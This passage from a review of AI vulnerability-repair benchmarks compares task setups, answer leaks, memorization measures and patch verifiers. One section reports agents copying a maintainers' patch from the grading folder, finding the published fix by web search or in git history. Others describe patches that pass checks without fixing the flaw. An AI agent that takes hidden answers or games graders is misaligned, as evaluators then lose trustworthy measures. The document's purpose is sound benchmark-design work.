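The table compares these benchmarks with CWE-bench and PatchBench, which moves old flaws into newer code by a method explained at the end of this section. PatchEval's row covers only its executable tasks, and the number of CWEs for LiveCVEBench comes from Luo and colleagues.

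| Benchmark | Source of the flaws | Tasks | CWEs | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchEval, Wei and colleagues | Public CVEs | 230 | 39 | Real flaws with cleaned-up fixes | Fixes are public; flaws that are slow to reproduce are missing |
| Vul4Py, Bui and colleagues | Public CVEs with a developer's test | 100 | 60 | Maintainers' tests judge the repair | Fixes are public; Python only |
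| LiveCVEBench, *CVE-Factory* | New public CVEs, added continuously | 190 | 74 | Some flaws are newer than the models | The task set keeps changing |
| SecProbe, Luo and colleagues | Injected into generated software | 353 | 151 | No published fix; adjustable difficulty | Artificial programs |
| PatchBench, Shen and colleagues | Old fuzzing finds moved into newer code | 213 | 16 | Real flaws, but the old patch no longer fits | C and C++ only; few types of flaw |
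| CWE-bench, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | Injected into real repositories | 250 | 185 | No published fix; real surroundings | Flaws placed on purpose |

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that a benchmark with few classes of weakness (CWEs) may rank agents differently from one with many. This is plausible, but the differences between classes in their results are too uncertain to prove it.

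### How much the agent is told

A repair task can test whether a model remembers a published fix, whether it can find a flaw, or whether it can write a fix once it knows where the flaw is. Most tasks test some mixture, which depends on what the agent receives:

| What the agent receives | Example | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE number, the lines the human fix changed, build and validation commands | Vul4Py | Write the fix, or remember it |
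| Vulnerable function, CVE details, an older fix for a similar flaw | PatchEval, with location | Write the fix, or remember it |
| CVE details and the repository | PatchEval, without location | Find the code that matches the description, then fix it |
| Sanitizer report and a short description | SEC-bench, a set of C and C++ tasks | Trace the crash back to its cause, then fix it |
| A bug report in a user's words | LiveCVEBench | Work out what is wrong, find it and fix it |
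| A description of the software, but not of the flaw | SecProbe, CWE-bench | Discover the flaw, then fix it |

Wei and colleagues measured several of these steps on the same 230 vulnerabilities. They ran three agents with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, so the differences between the columns are more useful today than the levels. The table shows the number of successful repairs:

| Agent | Function given | Agent must find the function | Agent must find the function, with feedback |
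|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | 53 | 32 | 87 |
| OpenHands | 49 | 43 | 82 |
| Claude Code | 43 | 29 | Not reported |

SWE-Agent lost 21 repairs when it had to find the function itself. OpenHands lost only six, which could easily be chance since each task was attempted once. Even in the harder condition, the agents had a description of the vulnerability, so the results don't show how often they would find an unreported flaw.

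The accuracy of the location also matters. In another experiment, three models without tools received the vulnerable function, with or without a hint about the line. They averaged 46.3 repairs with no hint, 54.3 when the hint gave the exact lines, and 42.7 when it pointed more than five lines away from them. A benchmark that gives an agent the output of an inaccurate detection tool could therefore make the agent look worse than if it had received no hint.

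Feedback had the largest effect. After a failed attempt, the model received the compiler's errors or the result of the failed PoC and could try again. Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro made 52 repairs with no feedback, 122 with five rounds of it and 134 with ten. But the feedback came from the same kind of checks that decided the score, so the model could adjust its patch until it passed them. A maintainer who has a working PoC from a researcher can do this too, but a company auditing its code for unknown flaws has no PoC to test against.

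Wei and colleagues also removed the CVE and CWE details and the example of an older fix, which they together call knowledge. Each of the ten models without tools then made between 12 and 23 fewer repairs. OpenHands made only one fewer, perhaps because it could read the surrounding code. It's unclear why the knowledge helped the other models so much. The description may explain the flaw, but it may also lead a model to reproduce a fix from its training data. Showing the description without any identifying details would help to separate these explanations.

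Vul4Py shows that vulnerabilities can be hard to fix even when a system is given the line numbers of the human fix, as every system was in Bui and colleagues' tests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced four correct repairs out of 100 when it had to answer immediately, and 41 when it worked through OpenHands, where it could run the project and revise its patch. Newer models would probably do better in both conditions, but the comparison shows how much of a repair score can come from being able to test a patch.

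### Build instructions and proofs of concept

Small differences in the instructions can also change the score. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) tested this in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, the Northwestern study from the previous section. They used 112 past bugs (25 in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust) from 84 open-source projects. Each bug has a PoC, regression tests and a developer's test. They included a bug only if the maintainers' own patch passed every check and the project could be built and tested in under half an hour.

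They ran Claude Sonnet 4 in the OpenCode harness on all 112 bugs, once with each project's build and test scripts in the prompt and once without them. In a second experiment, they kept the scripts in the prompt and added the PoC for the Go and C/C++ bugs.

| Bugs | Extra information | PoC blocked (%) | Developer's test passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++ | None | 72.0 | 28.0 |
| C/C++ | Build and test scripts | 92.0 | 36.0 |
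| C/C++ | Scripts and PoC (mostly unreadable data) | 92.0 | 36.0 |
| Go | None | 72.6 | 40.3 |
| Go | Build and test scripts | 69.4 | 41.9 |
| Go | Scripts and PoC (readable program) | 95.2 | 48.4 |
| Rust | None | 80.0 | 56.0 |
| Rust | Build and test scripts | 84.0 | 56.0 |

The scripts mattered in C and C++ but hardly at all in Go and Rust. An agent has to build a project before it can test its patch, and Le and colleagues attribute the difference to how each language's projects are built. Go and Rust have standard commands that an agent can guess, while C and C++ projects use many different build systems.

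The explanation makes sense, but the 20-point rise is less certain than it sounds. It is a difference of five bugs out of 25 (23 instead of 18), from one run of each condition. Even if no bug went the other way, chance alone would produce a five-to-nil split in either direction about 6% of the time.

The effect of the PoC is much clearer in Go, where the agent blocked 59 of the 62 bugs with a PoC and 43 without one. A Go PoC is a short program that calls the vulnerable code, so the agent can see which function is involved and what goes wrong. The C and C++ PoCs were mostly files that crash a program when it opens them, and giving the agent one made no difference. Le and colleagues conclude that the form of a PoC matters more than whether the agent gets one. Their evidence that unreadable PoCs don't help is weaker. The agent already blocked 23 of the 25 C and C++ PoCs without seeing them,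 so it had little room to improve, and its bug descriptions already included a crash trace.

Passes on the developer's tests rose much less. In Go, the readable PoC led to 16 more blocked PoCs but only four more passes on the developer's test. Much of the improvement therefore came from stopping one known input, with few additional patches that behaved as the maintainers intended. Anyone who builds a benchmark around a PoC should report results with and without showing it to the agent, and publish the exact prompt. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better agent or a more helpful prompt.

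### Answers left within reach

Agents sometimes get information that nobody meant to give them. Le and colleagues describe three such leaks in their runs of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

One was the web search mentioned in the previous section. The agent based its patch on the published fix and cited the web page in its closing message. The patch passed both the PoC and the developer's test, so the search could not be detected from the score.

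Another leak came from git, the system most projects use to record changes. If a benchmark copies a project with its full history, the copy may include fixes made after the vulnerable version. In Le and colleagues' example, a similar problem had occurred before, according to the bug report, and the agent found the change it needed by looking up the earlier fix in the history. A human developer would do the same, so this is a fault in the benchmark and doesn't necessarily mean the agent was dishonest.

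In the third case, an early version of the harness stored the build scripts in the same folder as the maintainers' patch and the developer's test. The agent was told to consult that folder, found the patch and made identical edits. Le and colleagues estimate that mistakes of this kind affected about 5% of cases in a full run, more than the 2.9 points between first and fourth place on CWE-bench.

These weaknesses are common. Of the 13 benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues surveyed, six supply the full project history without cleaning it, and none blocks internet access at the network level. The precautions are mostly simple:

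- **Close the network.** Switching off the agent's search tool isn't enough, because an agent with a command line can still download files. The container should reach only the model's API, as in CWE-bench.
- **Remove the history.** Le and colleagues delete it and start a new one that contains only the vulnerable version. Bui and colleagues told agents not to use the history, which works only if they obey.
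- **Store grading files elsewhere.** The agent's container should never contain the reference patch or the hidden tests. The agent should also run without administrator rights, in case something is left there by mistake.
- **Hold some tasks back.** Private tasks, like the 150 in CWE-bench, can't leak into training through the benchmark's own release. This doesn't help if a private task uses a public CVE, because the fix is already public.

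### Fixes that models remember

None of the first three precautions can remove a fix that a model already learned in training. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect Vul4Py, but they think the effect is limited because Claude Sonnet 4 repaired only four vulnerabilities without tools, and it should have done better if models simply remembered the fixes. But a model without tools had to produce a patch in an exact format at the first attempt, so it could remember the idea of a fix and still fail. An agent can look around the code, which may help it remember more, and can correct the details.

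Shen and colleagues tried to measure remembering directly, by comparing AI patches with the patches that developers had written. Ordinary text comparison works poorly for this, since renaming an error message can make two equivalent patches look different. Their measure, DiffBLEU, is a weighted average of four scores between 0 and 1:

- the overlap in short sequences of code in the changed lines (30%)
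- the same overlap, with extra weight on programming keywords (30%)
- the share of matching structure, such as conditions and loops, in the code around the change (20%)
- the share of matching links between variables and the statements that use them (20%)

Before comparing the changed lines, DiffBLEU removes comments and replaces fixed text and numbers with placeholders. It also keeps added and deleted lines apart, so adding a check doesn't count as similar to deleting the same check. If comparing two patches gives four scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the total is 0.27 + 0.27 + 0.14 + 0.12 = 0.80.

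Shen and colleagues count a patch as likely memorised if it scores above 0.75. They set this threshold using 100 AI patches that three security researchers had compared with the developers' patches, and tested it on another 100. In the second sample, every patch above the threshold was similar to the developer's, as were only 1.1% of those below it. That rate means one missed patch among roughly 90, so at most 13 patches scored above the threshold. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but it is based on very few cases.

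They then applied DiffBLEU to the 300 tasks in SEC-bench. Each model worked once without tools, seeing only the code around the vulnerability, and once as an agent with the whole repository:

| Model | Without tools (%) | As an agent (%) | Agent's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3 | 22.0 | Codex |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7 | 27.7 | Claude Code |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0 | 24.3 | OpenHands |
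| Average | 11 | 25 | |

The percentages are the share of patches above the threshold. On average, a quarter of the agents' patches closely matched the historical fix. Shen and colleagues suggest that seeing more of the code helps a model recall what it learned.

There are at least two other explanations. Many security fixes are short, and two competent programmers might well add the same bounds check in the same place. Agents can also test their work, so they probably write more correct patches, and correct patches tend to resemble the developer's. The agents may also have found some of the answers in the repository. According to Le and colleagues, SEC-bench keeps the full project history, which only an agent could search. The 25% is therefore better treated as a reason for caution about old vulnerabilities than as a measure of memorization. Shen and colleagues say they can't identify what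 was in the training data.

To reduce the problem while still using real flaws, PatchBench takes old vulnerabilities from ARVO and changes them in several steps.

The first step is to select flaws whose cause lies away from the crash. In mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, the compiler packed a function's arguments wrongly, and a different part of the program crashed later. The agent added a check where the crash happened but did not fix the compiler. Such patches are common. On SEC-bench, 81% of the patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function named in the crash trace, the list of functions that were running when the program failed. PatchBench therefore accepts a flaw only if the developer's fix was outside that list. It also compares the crash trace with the list of functions that were running when the program first reached the faulty code, and requires that at most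 half of all the functions in the two lists appear in both.

Next, Shen and colleagues transplant the flaw. They reverse the developer's fix to get a change that reintroduces the vulnerability, then search for the newest version of the project where that change still works. The project must still compile, the PoC must cause the same error, and the developer's fix must still stop it.

At this point a remembered patch could still work, so they also mutate the code around the flaw. Automatic tools rename variables, rewrite loops, swap the order of operations or move a condition into a new function, without changing what the program does. The researchers repair anything this breaks and write a new reference patch by hand.

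On the resulting 213 tasks, the share of patches above the threshold fell to 0.0% for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.4% for Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and 0.9% for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. About 40% of the patches scored zero because they changed different parts of the code than the reference patch did.

This is good evidence that agents can no longer pass by reproducing the old patch word for word, but weaker evidence that memorization no longer helps them. A model may still have memorized which function the developers changed and could adapt the fix to the new variable names, which would lower its DiffBLEU score because the text differs. The vulnerabilities are also harder to locate than those in SEC-bench, which would reduce similarity to the old patch even without mutation. Running the same agents on the original and mutated versions of each vulnerability would separate these effects.

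## Checking that a patch works

A patch needs checking even if the agent never saw the published fix. Benchmarks do this with anything from one rerun of the PoC to thousands of generated inputs. The table lists six checks, roughly from weakest to strongest. Each row includes a faulty patch for the file server that passes that check and all the checks above it.

| Check | A faulty patch that still passes |
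|---|---|
| The code builds | Changes only a comment |
| The PoC no longer works | Switches downloads off |
| The old tests pass | Deletes the first `../` from the name |
| The developer's test passes | Checks the full path, but only in the download handler, which is all the test covers |
| Further attacks fail | Refuses every name with two dots in a row, including a harmless `notes..txt` |
| Harmless requests get the same answer as with a reference fix | Compares paths as text, so `/srv/shared-private/` counts as part of `/srv/shared`, and no test input tries it |

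### Building the code and rerunning the PoC

A build catches syntax errors and references to things that don't exist. It says nothing about security, because the vulnerable version builds too.

Rerunning the PoC is the most common security check, but a single run can miss flaws that depend on timing. Le and colleagues therefore run each PoC ten times and require that no run causes a crash related to the vulnerability. Their script checks for that particular crash because a repaired program may also stop with an error when it correctly rejects bad input.

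A PoC can also fail because the test environment is broken, so a missing file could be mistaken for a successful repair. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) therefore records one of three outcomes: the attack worked, the patch blocked it, or the run was inconclusive. Timeouts and failed builds count as inconclusive.

In *VulnRepairEval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count a repair as successful when the original exploit no longer works. They prefer a full exploit to a minimal trigger because it demonstrates the attack from start to finish. Their benchmark has 23 CVEs in Python projects. The best of the twelve models tested repaired five of them, and the average repair rate was about 7%.

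Those scores are low partly because the models, all from 2025 or earlier, commonly misidentified the vulnerable code in 60–78% of their attempts, and many other patches were unusable. The check was not strict, since a patch that blocked the one exploit but left a variant open would still have passed. Human developers also write such patches. In one of VulnRepairEval's examples, an incomplete fix for a CVE in PyYAML, a library for reading configuration files, led to a second CVE that let attackers run code.

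### Old tests and the developer's test

A bad patch can pass all of the roughly 18,700 existing tests for the PHP programming language. Le and colleagues illustrate this with a bug in `range()`, which lists the values between two endpoints. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example and includes the test that exposes the bad patch.

PHP gives every value a type number, such as 5 for a decimal number, 6 for a string (text) and 7 for an array (a list). If either endpoint has a type number of 6 or more, `range()` adds the two type numbers. If the total is below 12, it runs the code for numeric ranges. Otherwise it treats both endpoints as strings, because 6 + 6 = 12. But the decimal number and empty array in `range(9.9, [])` also total 12 (5 + 7), so PHP tries to read a number as text and crashes.

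The maintainers replaced the sum with a separate check of each endpoint, so mixed pairs now go to the numeric code. An AI repair tool instead added a check, just before the crash, that raises an error unless both endpoints are strings. Both patches stop the crash and pass the old tests.

However, PHP allows mixed endpoints on purpose. The call `range(9.9, '0')` should count down from 9.9 to 0.9, and the developer's test compares its output with the ten expected numbers. The maintainers' patch passes this test. The AI patch fails because it rejects the call with an error. (According to the test's title, this call used to crash PHP as well. With the type numbers above it would add up to only 11, so the simplified code in the two papers must leave out part of how PHP classifies `'0'`.)

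Le and colleagues also ran three Claude models on their 112 bugs, once each, in the same harness and with the same instructions:

| Model | PoC blocked (%) | Old tests passed (%) | Developer's test passed (%) | PoC-blocking patches that fail the developer's test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.7 | 97.3 | 43.8 | 43.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8 | 94.6 | 48.2 | 43.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2 | 94.6 | 60.7 | 32.7 |

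Projects' existing tests barely distinguish the models, because most of them cover features that already work, and few of those touch the lines that a security patch changes.

Across all three models, passes on the developer's test rose by 16.9 points and blocked PoCs by 12.5. Le and colleagues say that the developer's-test results improve much more slowly than the PoC results, but that is true only from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. The newest model is therefore better at repair as the maintainers understood it, as well as at stopping the crash. Part of the difference may come from comparing an Opus model with two from the cheaper Sonnet line. Le and colleagues' warning about PoC-only grading is better supported. Opus 4.7 blocks almost all of the benchmark's PoCs, yet a third of the patches that do so fail the developer's test.

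Yu and colleagues found a similar gap with older models and a larger set of tasks. Their benchmark, PVBench, has 209 vulnerabilities from 20 projects, mostly memory errors and failed internal checks. They ran three repair tools with two models each, and every combination had five attempts at each vulnerability. Of the 6,270 attempts, 2,952 blocked the PoC and passed the old tests, but 1,250 of those (42.3%) failed the developer's test. That share was between 32% and 50% for every combination, so the gap can't be due to one bad tool.

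Passing the developer's test isn't proof of a good repair either. Yu and colleagues compared all 1,702 patches that passed with the maintainers' own fixes:

| Assessment of the patch | Patches | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the maintainers' fix | 1,266 | 74.4 |
| Correct, but less clearly so | 208 | 12.2 |
| Correct, but slower or needs more memory | 56 | 3.3 |
| Gets round a check by an improvised route | 172 | 10.1 |

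They count the last group as incorrect. A developer's test is usually a short addition to the project's test suite, written to confirm one fix. The developer had no reason to anticipate every way an AI model might get the repair wrong.

### Further attacks on the same flaw

A verifier can catch more incomplete repairs by trying new attacks. The mruby vulnerability from the previous section shows why new attacks are needed. A function call with up to 14 arguments passes them one by one, and a call with 15 or more packs them into an array. One kind of assignment adds two arguments, so the compiler should start packing when the programmer supplies 13. Because of a wrong constant, it started at 14. With exactly 13, the part of mruby that runs the program received 15 separate arguments where it needed an array, and read memory it should not have.

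The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent instead added a check where the crash occurred, which stops the code that assigns to part of a string from reading a value as an array when it isn't one. This blocks the PoC, but other operations read their arguments in the same way without the check, and a similar assignment to part of an array still causes the memory error. Testing the patch with one more crashing input, such as that assignment, would show that the fix is incomplete.

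Shen and colleagues generate additional crashing inputs by fuzzing the vulnerable program in two ten-minute stages. The first follows the PoC's path through the program and then branches off, while the second explores more widely. They keep every input that crashes the vulnerable version but not a version with the reference fix, and an agent's patch must prevent all of these crashes. The first stage found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, compared with 4 for the second. A benchmark that only fuzzes broadly will therefore find few variants of the flaw it is supposed to test.

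This kind of fuzzing relies on a sanitizer, which can't detect flaws like the one in the file server, so someone has to write the extra attacks for those flaws.

Iranmanesh and colleagues use an AI agent to check patches. In their system, P2Patch, one agent writes a working attack, another repairs the program until the attack fails, and the first then looks for a different way to exploit the same flaw. They tested it on 101 CVEs in C, C++ and Java projects. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found another working exploit after the patch had blocked the original one. The real share of incomplete first patches may be higher, because the attacker had a limited budget and may have missed some exploits.

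They then scored the final patches with separate attacks that neither agent had seen, since an attack used to improve a patch can't also give an independent measure of it. Some of these attacks worked on the vulnerable version but failed against the official fix. Claude Code's single-pass patches blocked 78.1% of them, and P2Patch's blocked 84.7%. Other attacks also worked against the official fix. Claude Code's patches blocked 42.1% of those and P2Patch's blocked 62.5%, so an AI patch can sometimes close a gap that the official fix left open.

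One of those gaps was a path traversal flaw in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`, which the library would write outside the chosen folder. In 2016, the maintainers added a check that each file's full path started with the folder's full path. But the check compared the two paths as text. If the file server had the same check, a request for `../shared-private/plan.txt` would get through, because `/srv/shared-private/plan.txt` starts with `/srv/shared`. The maintainers corrected this in 2025 by adding a slash to the end of the folder's path before comparing. In all, Iranmanesh and colleagues confirmed 14 gaps in official fixes that the projects later closed, in one case after nine and a half years.

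Benchmark builders should include hidden attacks that the official fix was never tested against. If one of these attacks gets through the reference patch, the builders should repair the patch before giving the task to any agent.

### Comparing behaviour with a reference fix

The agent's patch for mruby has another defect that causes no crash. If the first loose argument is an array, the new check passes. The program then treats that array as the complete list of arguments and uses the wrong values. Only a check of the program's results can catch this.

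AutoPatchBench (Meta, 2025) tests patches for 136 C and C++ vulnerabilities found by fuzzing. A patch must build, stop the original crash and survive ten minutes of fuzzing. A script then runs the agent's version of the program and a version with the reference patch on the same inputs. It pauses both at a function that leads to the code changed by either patch, and compares the arguments, local variables and return values.

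Meta tested several models that were available in early 2025 on 113 of the simpler cases. The models produced a patch that built and stopped the crash in around 60% of cases, but passed every check in only 5–11%. Newer models would score higher on both measures. If the comparison is accurate, the drop still shows how many patches stop a crash by changing what the program does.

Meta had security experts check that, using 44 patches that had survived the fuzzing:

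| | Comparison accepts | Comparison rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 5 | 0 |
| Experts reject | 7 | 32 |

The experts rejected 39 of the 44 patches that had passed ten minutes of broad fuzzing. The comparison caught 32 of those 39. But seven of the 12 patches it accepted were wrong, so even the 5–11% may be too generous. It accepted all five good patches, which is weak evidence that it never rejects one, because a comparison that wrongly rejected 30% of good patches would still accept all five about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

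Some of the errors have known causes. If both versions time out, the script counts them as equivalent. It also ignores any value whose name contains "build" or "time", to avoid false alarms from version numbers and clocks. On some tasks, the PoC never reaches the point where the script pauses the reference version, so the script has nothing to compare.

Shen and colleagues also point out that comparing local variables would be too strict, because two correct programs can reach the same result through different intermediate values. PatchBench therefore compares only final outputs, such as decoded data or generated files, on harmless inputs, meaning those that trigger no sanitizer error in either the vulnerable version or the reference version. It also checks that the agent's version triggers no new errors on these inputs and passes every unit test that the reference version passes. Before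 the comparison, Shen and colleagues run the reference version three times and drop any input whose output varies.

The results for five of the eleven agents they tested, and the average for all eleven, were:

| Agent | PoC blocked (%) | All crashing inputs blocked (%) | Behaviour preserved (%) | Everything passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 70.0 | 58.2 |
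| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |
| Average of all eleven | 83.1 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 45.3 |

Grading by the PoC alone would inflate the average solve rate from 45.3% to 83.1%, a factor of 1.83. It would also distort comparisons between agents. GPT-5 in OpenHands and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex are one point apart on the PoC but 17 points apart when every check counts. Gemini 3.5 Flash looks much weaker than GPT-5 on the PoC, but the two solve about the same number of tasks when every check counts.

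The factor of 1.83 comes from PatchBench, whose tasks are deliberately difficult. It contains only flaws whose cause lies away from the crash, and a patch at the crash site is much more likely to be wrong for these than for an average vulnerability. Even so, other studies found similar inflation. In PVBench, the number of attempts that pass the basic checks is 1.73 times the number that also pass the developer's test. In Le and colleagues' experiment, the ratio of blocked PoCs to passes on the developer's test falls from 1.77 for Sonnet 4 to 1.49 for Opus 4.7. No single factor can correct a PoC-only score, because the inflation depends on both the tasks and the model.

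Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol produced 81 patches that blocked the PoC but failed PatchBench's other checks. In 41 of them, the agent had added a check near the crash, as in mruby. Other failures changed what the program does. In assimp, a library for 3D models, Claude Code prevented an overflow by rewriting a loop, but the program then returned the wrong number of faces. In nDPI, which analyses network traffic, an agent called Buttercup deleted the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections, which removed the feature along with the vulnerability.

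PatchBench's output comparison catches some bad patches that its other checks miss. When Shen and colleagues removed the comparison and kept everything else, the average solve rate rose by 8.1 points. They then read the 18 Codex patches that had failed only this comparison and found that none had properly fixed the vulnerability. This suggests that the comparison rarely rejects good patches, although 18 patches from one agent is a small sample.

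The complete set of checks still accepts some bad patches. Shen and colleagues found by manual review that 7.1% of the passing patches from Codex and 6.8% of those from Atlantis, an agent built for a repair competition, left part of the root cause in place. For Codex, that is about 9 of 126 patches, and excluding them would lower its solve rate from 59% to 55%. Fuzzing had produced no input that reached the remaining problem.

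Output comparison is also limited because it needs a correct version of the program, which a benchmark has but a company repairing a new vulnerability doesn't. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one instead. This can catch a deleted feature, but it will also flag any change in behaviour that a correct repair requires.

### Good patches that fail

Each added check can also reject a good patch. In the PHP example, the failed test revealed a real mistake, because the function is supposed to accept mixed endpoints. But other developer tests require details that have little to do with security. One test for libxml2, a library that reads XML files, requires a particular error message about a "circular substitution group". A patch that detects the same problem and safely rejects the file would fail if its message were worded differently, and an agent could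 hardly guess the wording unless the program already used it elsewhere. A test for exiv2, which reads image data, requires a specific exit code and specific printed text.

The PVBench results are consistent with some of its tests being unfair. For 28% of the vulnerabilities, the tools produced patches that blocked the PoC and passed the old tests, but none of up to 30 attempts passed the developer's test. Yu and colleagues conclude that repairability depends mostly on the vulnerability. The tools may all have misunderstood these flaws in the same way, or the tests may have required something nobody could infer from the code. Yu and colleagues trace the failures to missed root causes, violated specifications and departures from what the developers intended. A patch that departs only from the developers' intention can still be secure.

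A patch can therefore fail a developer's test and still be good. Le and colleagues recommend treating the pass rate on these tests as a lower bound on patch quality. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the bound isn't strict, because about a tenth of the passing patches in PVBench were wrong. For a set like theirs, the true share of good repairs probably lies between the pass rate on the developer's tests and the pass rate on the PoC. Narrowing that range requires a person to read the failed patches.

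Sometimes a test failure is recorded for reasons unrelated to the patch. In one of Le and colleagues' runs, an agent correctly repaired Fiber, a web framework, then added its own tests to an existing file that the developer's test also changed. The grading program couldn't combine the two sets of edits, so it recorded a failure without running the developer's test. Such collisions affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run. Le and colleagues now restore the affected test files before adding the developer's test, which takes little work and also undoes any tampering with those files.

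The harness can cause similar false failures. Claude Code sent every command to a second, smaller model for a safety check, but Le and colleagues had not connected that model to their system. Each check therefore hung for about two minutes before the command ran. An agent working on a large project could run out of time waiting for these checks, and its failure would look like a lack of skill.

Gatti Pinheiro's five faulty tests show how an overly strict verifier can get through quality control. Many of the official fixes in his benchmark came without tests, so he gave a Claude Sonnet model the advisory, the vulnerable code and the official fix, and had it write the missing tests. He accepted a test if it failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the repaired one. This procedure doesn't check whether a test accepts correct repairs other than the official one, and a model given the official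 fix may well write a test that depends on that fix's details.

The correction raised each model's score by 3 to 7 points by changing the results of only two to four of its 60 runs. The order of the models stayed the same. Some comparisons between OpenAI's and Poolside's models had not been statistically significant before the correction, but all four that he reports were significant afterwards. In a small benchmark, a few bad tests can determine whether a difference between models is statistically significant.

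To find such errors, a benchmark builder needs several different correct patches. The builder can write them by hand or collect them from agents, as CWE-bench did when it reviewed disagreements between its judges and its verifiers. If a patch fails a test but a reviewer can't demonstrate an attack or a broken feature, the test is probably wrong.

The reference fix can also be wrong. Gatti Pinheiro found official fixes that were insufficient and others that introduced a new vulnerability. A verifier that compares behaviour with such a reference will fail a better patch. If a benchmark used the 2016 version of plexus-utils as its reference, for example, a patch that added the missing slash would make the code refuse some archives that the reference unpacks. The verifier would count this as a change in behaviour and fail the only complete repair.

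### Judging a patch without running it

Since tests take so long to write, some researchers grade patches from their text, using software or a model. Yu and colleagues list several repair systems whose developers scored patches by their textual similarity to the official fix. This method takes little effort but is unreliable. A patch can match the official one almost word for word and still fail because of one wrong variable name, while a good repair in another part of the code scores close to zero.

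A language model can sometimes recognise that two differently written patches do the same thing. Wei and colleagues had two models judge patches for the 230 vulnerabilities in PatchEval that have working tests. The judges' verdicts matched the test results in 76–81% of cases. One judge passed a patch that contained a syntax error, and the judges also rejected some good patches because they looked different from the official fix.

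Agreement of 76–81% is less impressive than it sounds, because most patches in that benchmark fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working without tools or feedback, repaired 52 of the 230 vulnerabilities. A judge that rejected all its patches without reading them would have matched the test results 77% of the time.

*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared a judge model with the consensus of human reviewers. The judge worked from a rubric, a written list of what a valid patch must do, but the reviewers rejected about a third of the patches it accepted (a precision of 0.65). The reviewers sometimes disagreed with each other too, for example about whether to accept a patch that fixes the problem but also makes unnecessary changes.

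Using two judges doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026), two models tried to identify the step where each failed repair went wrong. Both gave an answer in 50 of 60 cases, and they chose the same step in 78% of those. The paper cautions that the judges may share biases, partly because they belong to the same model families as some of the agents they judged. If two judges share a mistaken standard for a good patch, their agreement makes a wrong verdict look more reliable.

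Wei and colleagues still consider model judges useful when an approximate answer is enough, but they treat running the code as the standard. In a benchmark, a judge's objection is therefore a good reason to write another test, but not to change a score.

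## Comparing benchmark scores with repairs in competitions and live software

A benchmark task ends when a patch passes the verifier, but fixing software that people use takes several more steps. Suppose an AI tool reports the file server's path traversal flaw and attaches a patch. Someone first has to triage the report by reproducing the flaw, judging how serious it is and checking whether anyone has already reported it. A maintainer then reviews the patch and accepts, rewrites or rejects it. The project then has to release a new version, and each operator has to install it. If any of these steps stalls, the server stays vulnerable, even if the model scores well on the benchmark.

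The evidence on repair outside benchmarks comes mainly from one large competition, a study of six recent CVEs, and companies' figures on their own programmes.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final. Their systems had about 143 hours to find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source C and Java projects without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

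Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK*, using the organisers' database. The final had 63 target vulnerabilities, covering 34 CWEs. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, basing them on older flaws, so that the systems couldn't rely on memorised fixes.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the finalists found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In one place DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities found, but 43 of 54 is 80%. The results count a repair if any one of the seven systems produced it, so they resemble pass@4 more than pass@1.

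DARPA also gives an average cost of about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost per success of any kind, such as a PoC, a patch or a correct verdict on a bug report, so it is not the cost of a repair. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing the total by the 43 repaired vulnerabilities gives about $8,300 each, which overstates the cost of repair alone because it includes the search for flaws and the work of several teams on the same flaw.

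The scoring was lenient about wrong answers. The organisers multiplied each challenge score by

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of a team's submissions that were accurate. A team with half its submissions wrong had a multiplier of 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94, so it lost only 6% of its points. The organisers wanted to encourage experiments, but a maintainer who received one bad patch for every good one would probably be less forgiving.

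Many failures had little to do with repair skill. The systems that finished second and third stopped working partway through the final. In the laboratory, two simpler agents between them repaired nine vulnerabilities that no finalist had repaired. In one of these cases, building the network tool Wireshark used up most of the 30 minutes that the winning system allowed for each vulnerability. Four flaws in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, went unrepaired because no system had triggered them. A benchmark that gives the agent one prepared task at a time avoids most of these problems, so its score will tend to overstate what an unattended system can do.

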